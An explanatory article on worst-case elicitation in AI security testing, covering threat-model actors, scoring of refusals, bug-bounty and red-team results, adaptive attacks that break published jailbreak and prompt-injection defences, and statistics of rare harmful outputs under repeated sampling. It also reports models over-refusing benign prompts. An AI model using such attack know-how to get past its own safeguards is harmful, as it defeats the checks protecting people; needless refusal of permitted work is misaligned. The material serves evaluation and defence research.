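# Worst-case elicitation in AI security threat models

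## What a model test samples and what a threat model assumes

In AI security, worst-case elicitation is the attempt to find the most harmful performance that a stated attacker, with stated access and resources, could obtain from an AI model. Elicitation is any procedure that gets a model to show a behaviour or an ability, such as rewording the prompt, supplying tools, sampling many times or training the model further. In default sampling, a simpler alternative, a tester runs the released model on ordinary prompts with standard settings and takes one or a few outputs. Companies and governments test whether models could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon, and default sampling can make a model look much safer than it is. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, warns that without elicitation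 evaluators may significantly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could get from a model.

### Drawing answers from a distribution

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, software picks one according to those probabilities, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. For a prompt x and an answer y made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

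P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A model assigns probabilities to a vast number of possible answers to a prompt, including right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and a test samples only a few of them. If a model solves a task on one attempt in five, three attempts will all fail about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and a tester who stops after those three failures will record that the model lacks the ability.

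Testers can reduce this randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, it always takes the most likely one. But METR, formerly ARC Evals, reported in its 2024 example protocol that success can vary a great deal between runs of the same agent on the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Under that protocol, a tester who wants to be 95% confident that a model falls below some level should repeat the whole set of tasks until the confidence interval lies entirely below that level, or else treat the model as above it.

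Drawing more samples only gives a better picture of one output distribution, and that distribution depends on conditions the tester chooses. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine how likely each output is for a given input. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data or tasks, changes the weights. A scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts, changes what the model receives as input and what it can do with its output. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports a very different result for one model on the same 200 coding tasks after a change of scaffold, though Compagna was writing for a security vendor about its own benchmark. Even a routine benchmark run involves such choices. For *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the testing company Vals AI left the temperature at its default but set the model's computing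 effort to the maximum.

### Ability and safeguard strength

A low score on a dangerous task may mean that the model cannot do the task, or only that it did not comply. Developers' safeguards against harmful use include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use and closing accounts. A test of ability measures what the model can do when it complies fully. A test of safeguard strength measures how much skill, time and money it takes to make the model comply, for instance by finding a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should have blocked. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses ability tests to determine whether a model needs protective measures, and uses attacks by a red team (people or programs assigned to find faults before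 others do) to determine whether those measures suffice.

The two are easily mixed up, even in a test that uses harmless exam questions. In June 2026 Vals AI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Anthropic had placed classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests, in front of the model, and they blocked many questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* explains that the company therefore passed refused tasks to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the score was 93.18%, in second place, when the older model filled in, and 55.56%, in 94th place, when every refusal counted as a failure.

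The higher score blends two models, and the lower one marks as wrong many questions that never reached Fable 5, so neither measures Fable 5's ability at science. If both scores come from the same runs, the 37.6 points between them are questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after a refusal. In that case, the safeguards stopped at least 37.6% of the test, and Fable 5 must have answered at least 89% of the remainder correctly (55.56 ÷ 62.38). The test doesn't measure its ability on the stopped questions, and scoring them as zero is badly misleading. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and the company launched it with almost all biology queries blocked because of what it could do in the wrong hands. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut biology-related fallbacks by about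 85%, so a repeat of the exam could now give a different score without any change in the model. An average over many subjects can hide these effects. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, its overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

Evaluators have no common rule for scoring refusals. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents in computer security, logs them separately but counts them as failures in its raw score, pass@1, on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) drops refused runs from the denominator of its pass rate. *PentestEval* (2025) reruns them and does not count them against the model's ability, which made little difference with only 6 refusals in 648 runs. The choice matters much more for a model that refuses often. Counting refusals as failures measures the product as customers experience it. Dropping them measures ability only on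 the tasks the model didn't refuse, which are probably milder, and rerunning works only if refusals are occasional. The refusal rate is also unstable. LatchBio, a biology software company, found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time on one benign biology benchmark in one scaffold and 16.8% in another.

It also matters whether a prompt was blocked by an outside filter or refused by the model behind it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) counts the two separately. In one comparison, the filter's blocks rose from 28 to 98 while the model's own refusals fell from 34 to 1. The combined count improved from 62 to 99, but the 98 blocked prompts never reached the model, so the new total gives almost no evidence about how the model would respond if someone ran it without the filter.

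A model can also appear safe because it is unable to act. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone and removed the screenshots they relied on. Unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1% of cases, but the share of cases with no relevant action rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

Developers can avoid most of this by testing a helpful-only model, which they have trained to comply with every request. Outsiders seldom have that option. Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Claude Mythos 5, but not Mythos 5 itself, so independent testers could not remove the safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score without the classifiers would describe a model the public cannot reach. That objection is fair when assessing what customers could do with the model, but not what someone who has stolen it could do.

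### Four actors

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. Without one, "the worst the model can do" has no definite meaning, because a state laboratory could get worse things out of almost any model than a teenager could. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors differ in their technical skill at elicitation, knowledge of the field they want help with, and computing power. The four actors below recur throughout the subject.

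| Actor | Goal | Access | Budget | What the actor can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Everyday help, no harm intended | Public product | A few minutes | The prompt |
| Persistent user of a public service | A harmful result | Public product or programming interface | Weeks of attempts, fees, perhaps several accounts | Prompts, number of attempts, scaffold |
| Holder of open weights | A harmful result | A downloaded copy of the model | Own skill and computing power | All of the above, plus filters and the weights themselves |
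| Well-funded thief of weights | A harmful result, perhaps for a state | A stolen copy of an unreleased or restricted model | Specialist staff and large computing power | The same as for open weights, on a larger scale |

The persistent user has to get past the safeguards and then needs a model good enough to be worth the trouble, so both safeguard strength and ability matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) finds that attacks of this kind have become harder, but that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Anthropic's statement that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" is a claim about safeguard strength against this user.

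Once an actor holds the weights, the developer's filters and account controls are gone and refusal training is only an obstacle. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Bengio and colleagues point out that its developer cannot recall it, others can remove its safeguards more easily, and they can use it where nobody is monitoring. Testing only the public version, with its refusals intact, therefore reveals little about what this actor could do, which is why OpenAI fine-tuned its own gpt-oss models for dangerous tasks before releasing them. Someone who steals weights has the same freedom, with a bigger budget and possibly a stronger model. ARC Evals' protocol considers a person who steals the weights, then prompts or fine-tunes the model to carry out harmful tasks on its own.

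### Three scores for one task

Take one task, or one fixed set of tasks, and one scoring rule. Three quantities then describe the position:

- D is the score under default sampling.
- E is the best score the evaluator obtained, by whatever elicitation the evaluator tried.
- A is the best score the stated attacker could obtain, within the access and budget of the threat model.

The distance between an ordinary test and the attacker's result splits into two parts:

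A − D = (E − D) + (A − E)

The identity is algebraically trivial, since E cancels, but useful because its two parts rest on different kinds of evidence. An evaluator can measure E − D directly because both scores come from the evaluator's own runs. A is the score of someone who may not have started yet, so the elicitation gap, A − E, can only be estimated or argued for.

The gap can be positive or negative. E can be treated as the maximum over all the set-ups the evaluator tried, and A as the maximum over all those within the attacker's reach. If the evaluator's trials include everything the attacker could do, A cannot exceed E, apart from chance variation between runs. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats this as a comparison of labour and skills. A red team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than the lone terrorists it stands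 in for, but it is not more skilled than the whole open-source community. Safeguards can also make the gap negative, because a user of the public service has to get past them and an evaluator with a helpful-only model does not.

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests a model on 100 harmless exercises that imitate steps of a network intrusion. The model completes 10% of them under default sampling, so D = 10. The developer's team then uses a helpful-only version, a better scaffold and some fine-tuning, and completes 45%, so E = 45. Suppose we also knew what each actor would achieve with the same model after it is released or stolen.

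| Actor (invented figures) | A | A − D | E − D | A − E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 10 | 0 | 35 | −35 |
| Persistent user of a public service | 30 | 20 | 35 | −15 |
| Holder of open weights | 50 | 40 | 35 | +5 |
| Well-funded thief of weights | 65 | 55 | 35 | +20 |

The developer's measurement is the same in every row. It overstates the danger from the persistent user by 15 points and understates the danger from the thief by 20. When a company compares E with a capability threshold (the level of ability at which its safety framework calls for stronger protection), it is in effect assuming that A − E is small or negative for the attacker it has in mind.

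A large E − D does not support that assumption. The 35 points show that elicitation matters on this task, but the team may have come close to the model's best possible score or stopped well short of it. ARC Evals suggests checking whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve on the score. It also has testers tune their methods on one set of tasks and take the final score on another, so that methods that fit only the practice tasks don't inflate E. Neither precaution covers methods that nobody has invented yet. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper, notes many cases in which people drew previously hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. Because open weights stay in circulation, their A changes over time, and a threat model should state the period it covers.

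### Where default sampling is the right measure

D is the right number to use for the many questions about a model that involve no attacker. A hospital that wants to know how often a chatbot misstates a dose in ordinary use would learn little from the best answer in a thousand, or from the worst answer a determined saboteur could provoke. Shah and colleagues similarly distinguish harm caused by mistakes from harm involving an adversary, and say that standard engineering practices such as testing can greatly reduce the risk from mistakes.

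False refusals belong here too. The standard example, from *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024), is a model that declines to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a running program. *XSTest* (2023) tested several models of the time on safe prompts of this sort and found that GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of them. A jailbreak that recovered the answers would be irrelevant, because the person asking about Python will not use one.

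Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems often do well in controlled tests and worse in real conditions, so measuring D by default sampling on a controlled benchmark may make the product look better than it is. A tester who wants the error rate customers will see needs to sample prompts from real use and leave the filters and fallbacks on.

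## Why an attacker can find worse behaviour than an internal red team

In the invented example, the thief and the holder of open weights got more out of the model than the developer's own team did. The argument that this is likely to happen in practice has three premises:

1. Testers learn the worst result only among the procedures they tried.
2. Attackers will try procedures that the testers left out. Between them they make more attempts, have more time and more varied skills, adapt to the defence they meet, and can use methods that researchers publish after the release.
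3. An attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender has to stop every attempt.

Testers learn only about what they tried. Their best score, E, is a maximum, so one more procedure can raise it but cannot lower it, which makes E a lower bound on the worst the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, accept that a completed task proves the model can do at least that much. But they say that nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached a model's best performance, so a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the ability is missing. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem for safeguards in *The Attacker Moves Second*, arguing that experiments can show that a defence is broken but cannot prove that it is robust.

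Still, an attacker who tries only what the red team has already tried will get no further than the team did. So the argument holds only if attackers try something the testers left out and it works better. Some reasons to expect this are much stronger than others.

### Attempts and hours

Whether attackers have more time than the red team depends on which attackers we count. In Redwood Research's comparison, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists. At 40 hours a week each, the contractors would work 4,000 hours a week, which is probably more than the terrorists could work in total.

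Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding faults, on a prototype set of classifiers guarding the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, an attack strategy that works across many harmful requests. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make the model answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, and none succeeded.

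In February 2025 Anthropic opened a less restrictive version of the system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons to get through. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats with it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged to be universal, and another used one it judged to be borderline.

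Redwood's contractors would pass the demo's total in their first week, and nine full-time staff could work the bounty's 3,000 hours in roughly two months. A company can therefore pay for more hours of testing than a few hundred volunteers provide. Matching the combined time that hostile users of a popular product spend over a model's life is much harder, because the company's own staff have to move on to the next release.

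More recent tests were smaller. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts against a later version of the system. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. For Fable 5, SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports a public bounty of about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two jailbreaks that worked only on particular tasks.

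To interpret these zeros, suppose people find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, estimated roughly from the demo's one success in 3,700 hours of effort. The chance of finding none in h hours is then e^(−h/3700).

| Test | Hours | Universal jailbreaks found | Chance of finding none at the demo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty on the prototype | over 3,000 | 0 | 44% |
| Public demo | about 3,700 | 1 | 37% |
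| Red-teaming of the later classifiers | over 1,700 | 0 | 63% |
| Bug bounty on Fable 5 | about 1,000 | 0 | 76% |

A system as easy to break as the 2025 demo would have about a 75% chance of getting through a test the size of the Fable 5 bounty unbroken. Fable 5 may well be much harder to break, but 1,000 hours without a success can't establish that. Even if testers found one universal jailbreak per 330 hours on average, 5% of tests that long would find none. These percentages are rough because the demo's rate is based on a single success and the formula gives beginners' and experts' hours equal weight.

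### A crowd with varied skills

Attackers differ greatly in skill, and a larger group is more likely to include very skilled ones. In the demo, participants spent an average of about 11 hours each, and only four of the 339 got through all eight questions. If Anthropic had picked 20 participants at random, it would have had a 22% chance of including at least one of those four, and a 6% chance of including the one with the universal jailbreak. A company's red team consists of specialists, so its odds should be better. But a small team can work hard and still lack the one person who would have found the weakness.

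Nasr and colleagues found a similar effect in an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. One success among all the participants was enough to count, so we can infer little about a typical participant from this figure. It is still a reasonable measure for a public release, because whoever finds a jailbreak can pass it on to people who couldn't have found it themselves.

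Companies can pay outsiders to attack their systems before real attackers do. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* invites people to look for universal jailbreaks in its deployed systems, and in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for one in an unreleased system. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on the later classifiers, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank the British and American government testing bodies and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system. These outsiders add to the evaluator's result, so the fair comparison is between attackers and everyone the company recruited. However, bounties select for people who are willing to report what they find, and someone who plans to use a jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret.

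### Attacks that adapt to the defence

The best evidence on adaptation comes from the main experiment of Nasr and colleagues, who re-tested 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Developers typically test such defences with a fixed set of known attack prompts, or with a generic automated attack that uses little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead chose an attack suited to each defence, adjusted it to how the defence responded, allowed plenty of computing power, and checked the successes by hand. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

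Against two defences that reword the model's instructions, the attack success rate was as low as 1% with fixed attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones. Against MetaSecAlign, a defence that trains the model on examples of attacks, the rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. The most resistant of four filters still failed against 71% of attacks.

Ten of the 12 defences target prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Only two target jailbreaks, which are the main concern when a persistent user wants dangerous help. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against one of these two and every time against the other. The study deliberately did not consider cost, so it shows that a capable attacker can break these defences, but not at what cost. It also tested each defence on its own, whereas a commercial service can combine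 several layers of defence and close accounts.

Another reason for caution in applying the study to company red teams is that several of its authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a company could assign people like them to attack its own product. The study compares weak testing with strong testing, and an internal team can do strong testing too. Its criticism applies much less to a company whose red team rebuilds its attacks for every new filter than to one that checks its safeguards only against old jailbreaks.

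Adaptive attacks also account for most of the remaining successes on recent commercial models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and had three judge models vote on each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks and blocked nearly all of the static ones. A company that tested only with static attacks would have concluded that little was left to fix.

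The attacker's other advantage is seeing the finished defence. An internal team mostly tests earlier versions, and the developer may change the system again after the last test. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers can still respond to attacks it notices. Anthropic points out that it left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demo, while in real use it could watch for accounts that repeatedly set them off and update the classifiers against a new attack.

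### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has attacked leading companies' models for years, with the companies' cooperation, and records how long each success takes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The report also compares safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. An expert broke the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, roughly 40 times the effort.

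Seven hours is still less than one working day, but it was real progress. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies credits this progress mainly to companies' investment in defences and much less to the models becoming more capable. He also says the progress is uneven. His team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Across recent models from different companies, the time ranged from around 30 minutes to around five hours.

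When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models by the estimated cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and reports a more than hundredfold difference. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

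A comparable expert needs at most AISI's seven hours, and might get lucky sooner. FAR.AI's $14,000 is a minimum only for the attacks FAR.AI ran, so a better method could cost less. A well-funded group could also spend many times that amount.

These figures support the idea that strong outsiders find jailbreaks that remain after a company's own work, but they are much weaker evidence about the average attacker. AISI's staff do this full time and expect that a novice would take far longer. Davies calls time a rough measure. The time needed can also drop suddenly, since a jailbreak that took an expert seven hours to invent may take the next person ten minutes to reuse once somebody has published it. He says every advance by defenders has led his own team to develop more sophisticated attacks, and he expects dedicated adversaries to do the same.

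### How much one success is worth

An attacker needs only one success, but it has to be a useful one. Getting a model to give a single bad answer is fairly easy. Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts against its 2025 classifiers, and about 440 (4.4%) worked. In the demo, all 339 participants got past the first question, but only four got past the eighth. Someone carrying out a long and difficult project needs help at many steps, so a universal jailbreak is a much more serious find than an isolated failure.

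The demo also made things easier for attackers in one respect, because participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough to count. A real attacker with no expertise would have to find out by following the instructions, which is slow and difficult.

Some jailbreaks also make the model worse at the task. Anthropic found that certain kinds lowered a model's score on GPQA Diamond, the science exam described earlier, from 74% to as low as 32%. But developers can't rely on this loss, because performance varied with the jailbreak. With the jailbreaks AISI found, the model gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

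Fable 5's release shows how hard it can be to judge what an attacker gains from a bypass. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the model came out on 9 June 2026, and the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. They had got past the safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's red-teaming and bounty had not prevented this bypass by outsiders. But Anthropic says its own tests confirmed that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, the safeguards failed, but the attacker gained little that was not already available elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. SecurityWeek reports that the company also disputed a separate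 jailbreak claim made shortly after the launch, so a public claim of success isn't enough to establish that a jailbreak worked.

### What evaluators have that attackers lack

Unlike the outsiders assumed in the comparison so far, a developer's red team may have the weights, a helpful-only model, large amounts of computing power and full knowledge of how the safeguards work. With the helpful-only model, the team can measure ability without breaking any safeguards, while a persistent user of a public service has to break them and may lose some performance in doing so. The asymmetry argument is therefore much weaker for ability tests than for safeguard tests, at least when the attacker is such a user.

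Inside knowledge helps with safeguard tests too. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on a defence called MELON succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers direct access to classifier scores, which let them refine their attacks. The company's automated red team for Fable 5 could return to an earlier point in a task whenever the safeguards blocked it, and had up to 400 turns. It still succeeded on only 5.4% of mostly simple cyber tasks, compared with 56.6% on Opus 4.8.

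Barnett and Thiergart set out the conditions under which evaluators could rule out danger from human misuse. The evaluators must be better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities. They must also identify, and reliably deal with, every route to harm that an attacker could exploit. Meeting these conditions may require keeping some tools and models from attackers, such as the means to fine-tune for a dangerous task or versions without safety training. If the evaluators meet the conditions and still cannot use the model to cause harm by any route, they can reasonably assume that it doesn't add to the risk of misuse.

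All of this depends on keeping the weights secure. Someone who obtains them can alter the model as freely as the evaluators can, and has no deadline. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that leaked or openly released weights put attackers in essentially the same position as the evaluators. Which group finds worse behaviour then depends on skill, money and time, and over a long enough period the attackers may have more of all three.

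They think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a nation state. Outsiders can't easily check the second comparison, because states keep their best capabilities secret. A state might also find it simpler to do the work itself than to coax it out of a mediocre model, but this becomes less likely as models surpass human experts or make an attack much cheaper. In 2024 they considered it extremely likely that existing evaluations were missing important threats or abilities. Their conditions are a better guide than that verdict, because evaluators and attackers have both gained computing power and staff since then.

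The difference between hosted and released weights matters most for methods published after release. Redwood accepts that a developer probably cannot find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". But it points out that when researchers publish a better way to fine-tune a model or equip it with tools, the red team can read the paper as easily as a lone attacker can. As long as the model stays on the developer's servers, the red team can repeat its tests with the new method, and the developer can tighten access if the results get worse. The red team can then keep its lead over lone attackers if it continues working after launch. If the weights are public or stolen, the same tests may reveal a new danger, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

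### Anthropic's goal for its own red team

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, says the company will develop its internal red-teaming until it is better at finding potential jailbreaks than the participants in its established bug bounty programmes are collectively. This goal is among the measures planned for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. The planned measures draw partly on the company's safety roadmap, whose goals the policy describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

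A company has little reason to announce a goal it has already met, so the wording suggests that the bounty participants were still ahead of the red team, or that Anthropic did not know which group was ahead. Anthropic doesn't state how far apart the groups are or how it compares them, such as by the number of jailbreaks found, the time to the first one or their severity. Bug bounty participants are also a modest standard for some threat models, since a red team that beat all of them might still be far less capable than a state with a stolen copy of the weights.

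The choice of measure could change the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the red team finds 30 jailbreaks and the outside participants find 20, with 10 on both lists. The red team has found more, but it has missed 10 that the participants found. Ecologists use such overlap to estimate the size of an animal population, by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number in common. Here that gives 30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60 jailbreaks in total, of which the two groups together have found 40. The method assumes that the groups search independently and that every jailbreak is equally easy to find. Both groups will tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

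## Rare harmful outputs and how their probability is estimated

An attacker does not always need a new jailbreak. Sending the same request again can be enough, because a model that nearly always refuses may still comply once in a while. Let p be the probability that one sampled answer to a given prompt shows the harmful behaviour, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the prompt's elicitation probability. If someone draws n answers independently, the chance that at least one of them is harmful is

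1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each answer has a probability p of 1 in 10,000 of being harmful. A tester who samples 100 answers has about a 1% chance of seeing a harmful one, while an attacker who samples 10,000 has about a 63% chance.

A model that gives no harmful answers in a test may still give them at a low rate. If each answer has probability p of being harmful, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on p. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

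| Answers drawn | Chance of at least one harmful answer if p is 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit on p after zero harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.003% |

To be 95% confident that the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million harmless answers in a row, and the result would apply only to that prompt.

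### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much repeating a request matters in practice. They sent 313 harmful requests from the public benchmark StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks, to five fairly small open-weight models trained to refuse such requests. For each request, they sampled one answer at temperature 0, then 10,000 at temperature 1. A small language model trained to judge harmfulness scored every answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

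| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These percentages are the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer, not the share of answers that were harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B, 74% of the 313 requests is about 232, so the result could reflect as few as 232 harmful answers among 3.13 million. At that rate, someone who automated repeated attempts would get a harmful answer to most requests, even though a single attempt would rarely produce one.

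The ranking of the models also changed with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request. A company that compared the two using default sampling could easily choose the worse one for a service that persistent attackers will use.

The change in temperature may explain part of the jump. The threshold for counting an answer as harmful was also fairly low. One answer that scored 0.75 opened with a warning about legal penalties and offered only general information "for educational purposes". The models ran without outside filters, so the percentages do not apply to a commercial service.

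### From one request to a whole test set

Using the average success rate over a test set as p in the formula can greatly overestimate the success rate after repeated attempts. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time on half of the requests and never on the other half. The average is 1%, and with p = 1% the formula gives a success rate of almost 100% after 1,000 attempts per request. The true figure is 50%, because repeating the attack doesn't help with the second half.

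Treating each request separately causes the opposite error. A request that survived 100 attempts has an observed success rate of zero, and zero stays zero however many attempts one projects. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by assuming that success rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. They fit the curve to the number of successes on each request. It then follows that the share of requests still unbroken shrinks as a power of the number of attempts. If R(n) is the share broken after n attempts,

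1 − R(N) ≈ (1 − R(n)) × (n/N)^α

where α comes from the fitted curve. With invented numbers, if 60% of requests are broken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the 40% still unbroken fall to about 20% after 1,000 attempts.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests with three automated attacks, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the method that treats observed rates as exact. In one case against GPT-4.1-mini, the true success rate was 92.62%, while the simpler method predicted 77.23% and the fitted curve predicted 89.44%. The fitted curve's predictions were still too low in nine of the 12 combinations, so the remaining error mostly makes the models look safer than they are.

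Hughes and colleagues had already reported in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) that jailbreak success rises along a regular curve as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues add an explanation of the curve's shape and a warning about comparing attacks on their first attempt. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than a rival on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The fitted values hold only for the attack, model, judge and set of requests that produced them.

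### Importance sampling

Ordinary sampling requires many answers when p is small because its precision depends on the number of harmful answers observed. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1% for p, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.048% to 0.18%. If p is 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about a million answers to see 100 harmful ones, or about 313 million for all 313 requests.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, an established statistical technique for rare events. It draws answers from a model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for the difference. For one prompt x the procedure is as follows:

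1. The tester makes an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. Angell and colleagues did this by shifting the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.
2. The tester draws k answers, y₁ to yₖ, from the altered copy, and the judge marks each as harmful (h = 1) or harmless (h = 0).
3. For each harmful answer, the tester computes the probability that the original model would produce exactly that text and divides it by the probability for the altered copy. This ratio is the answer's weight.
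4. The tester adds up the weights of the harmful answers and divides by k.

With P for the original model's probabilities and Q for the altered copy's, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ | x) / Q(yᵢ | x)

In an idealised example, the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered copy once in five, with every harmful answer made more likely by the same factor. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005. About 100 of 500 answers from the altered copy will be harmful, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.0005 ÷ 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. Its standard error is about 9% of that value. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million answers to be as precise.

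In practice, the reduction in the number of answers needed is far smaller than in the example. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The main difference from the example is that real weights are very uneven. An altered copy that is strongly inclined to produce harmful answers phrases them in ways the original model hardly ever would, so most answers get almost no weight and a few dominate the estimate. To keep the two models close, Angell and colleagues blended the altered copy's token probabilities with the original's, and could switch to the original after the opening tokens. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the combination expected to give the steadiest estimates.

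The researchers checked the method against brute-force estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers per request, leaving out requests for which brute force had found no harmful answers. The check therefore covers probabilities only down to roughly 1 in 10,000, where the brute-force estimates are noisy. The method also produced much smaller estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, which nobody could confirm by sampling.

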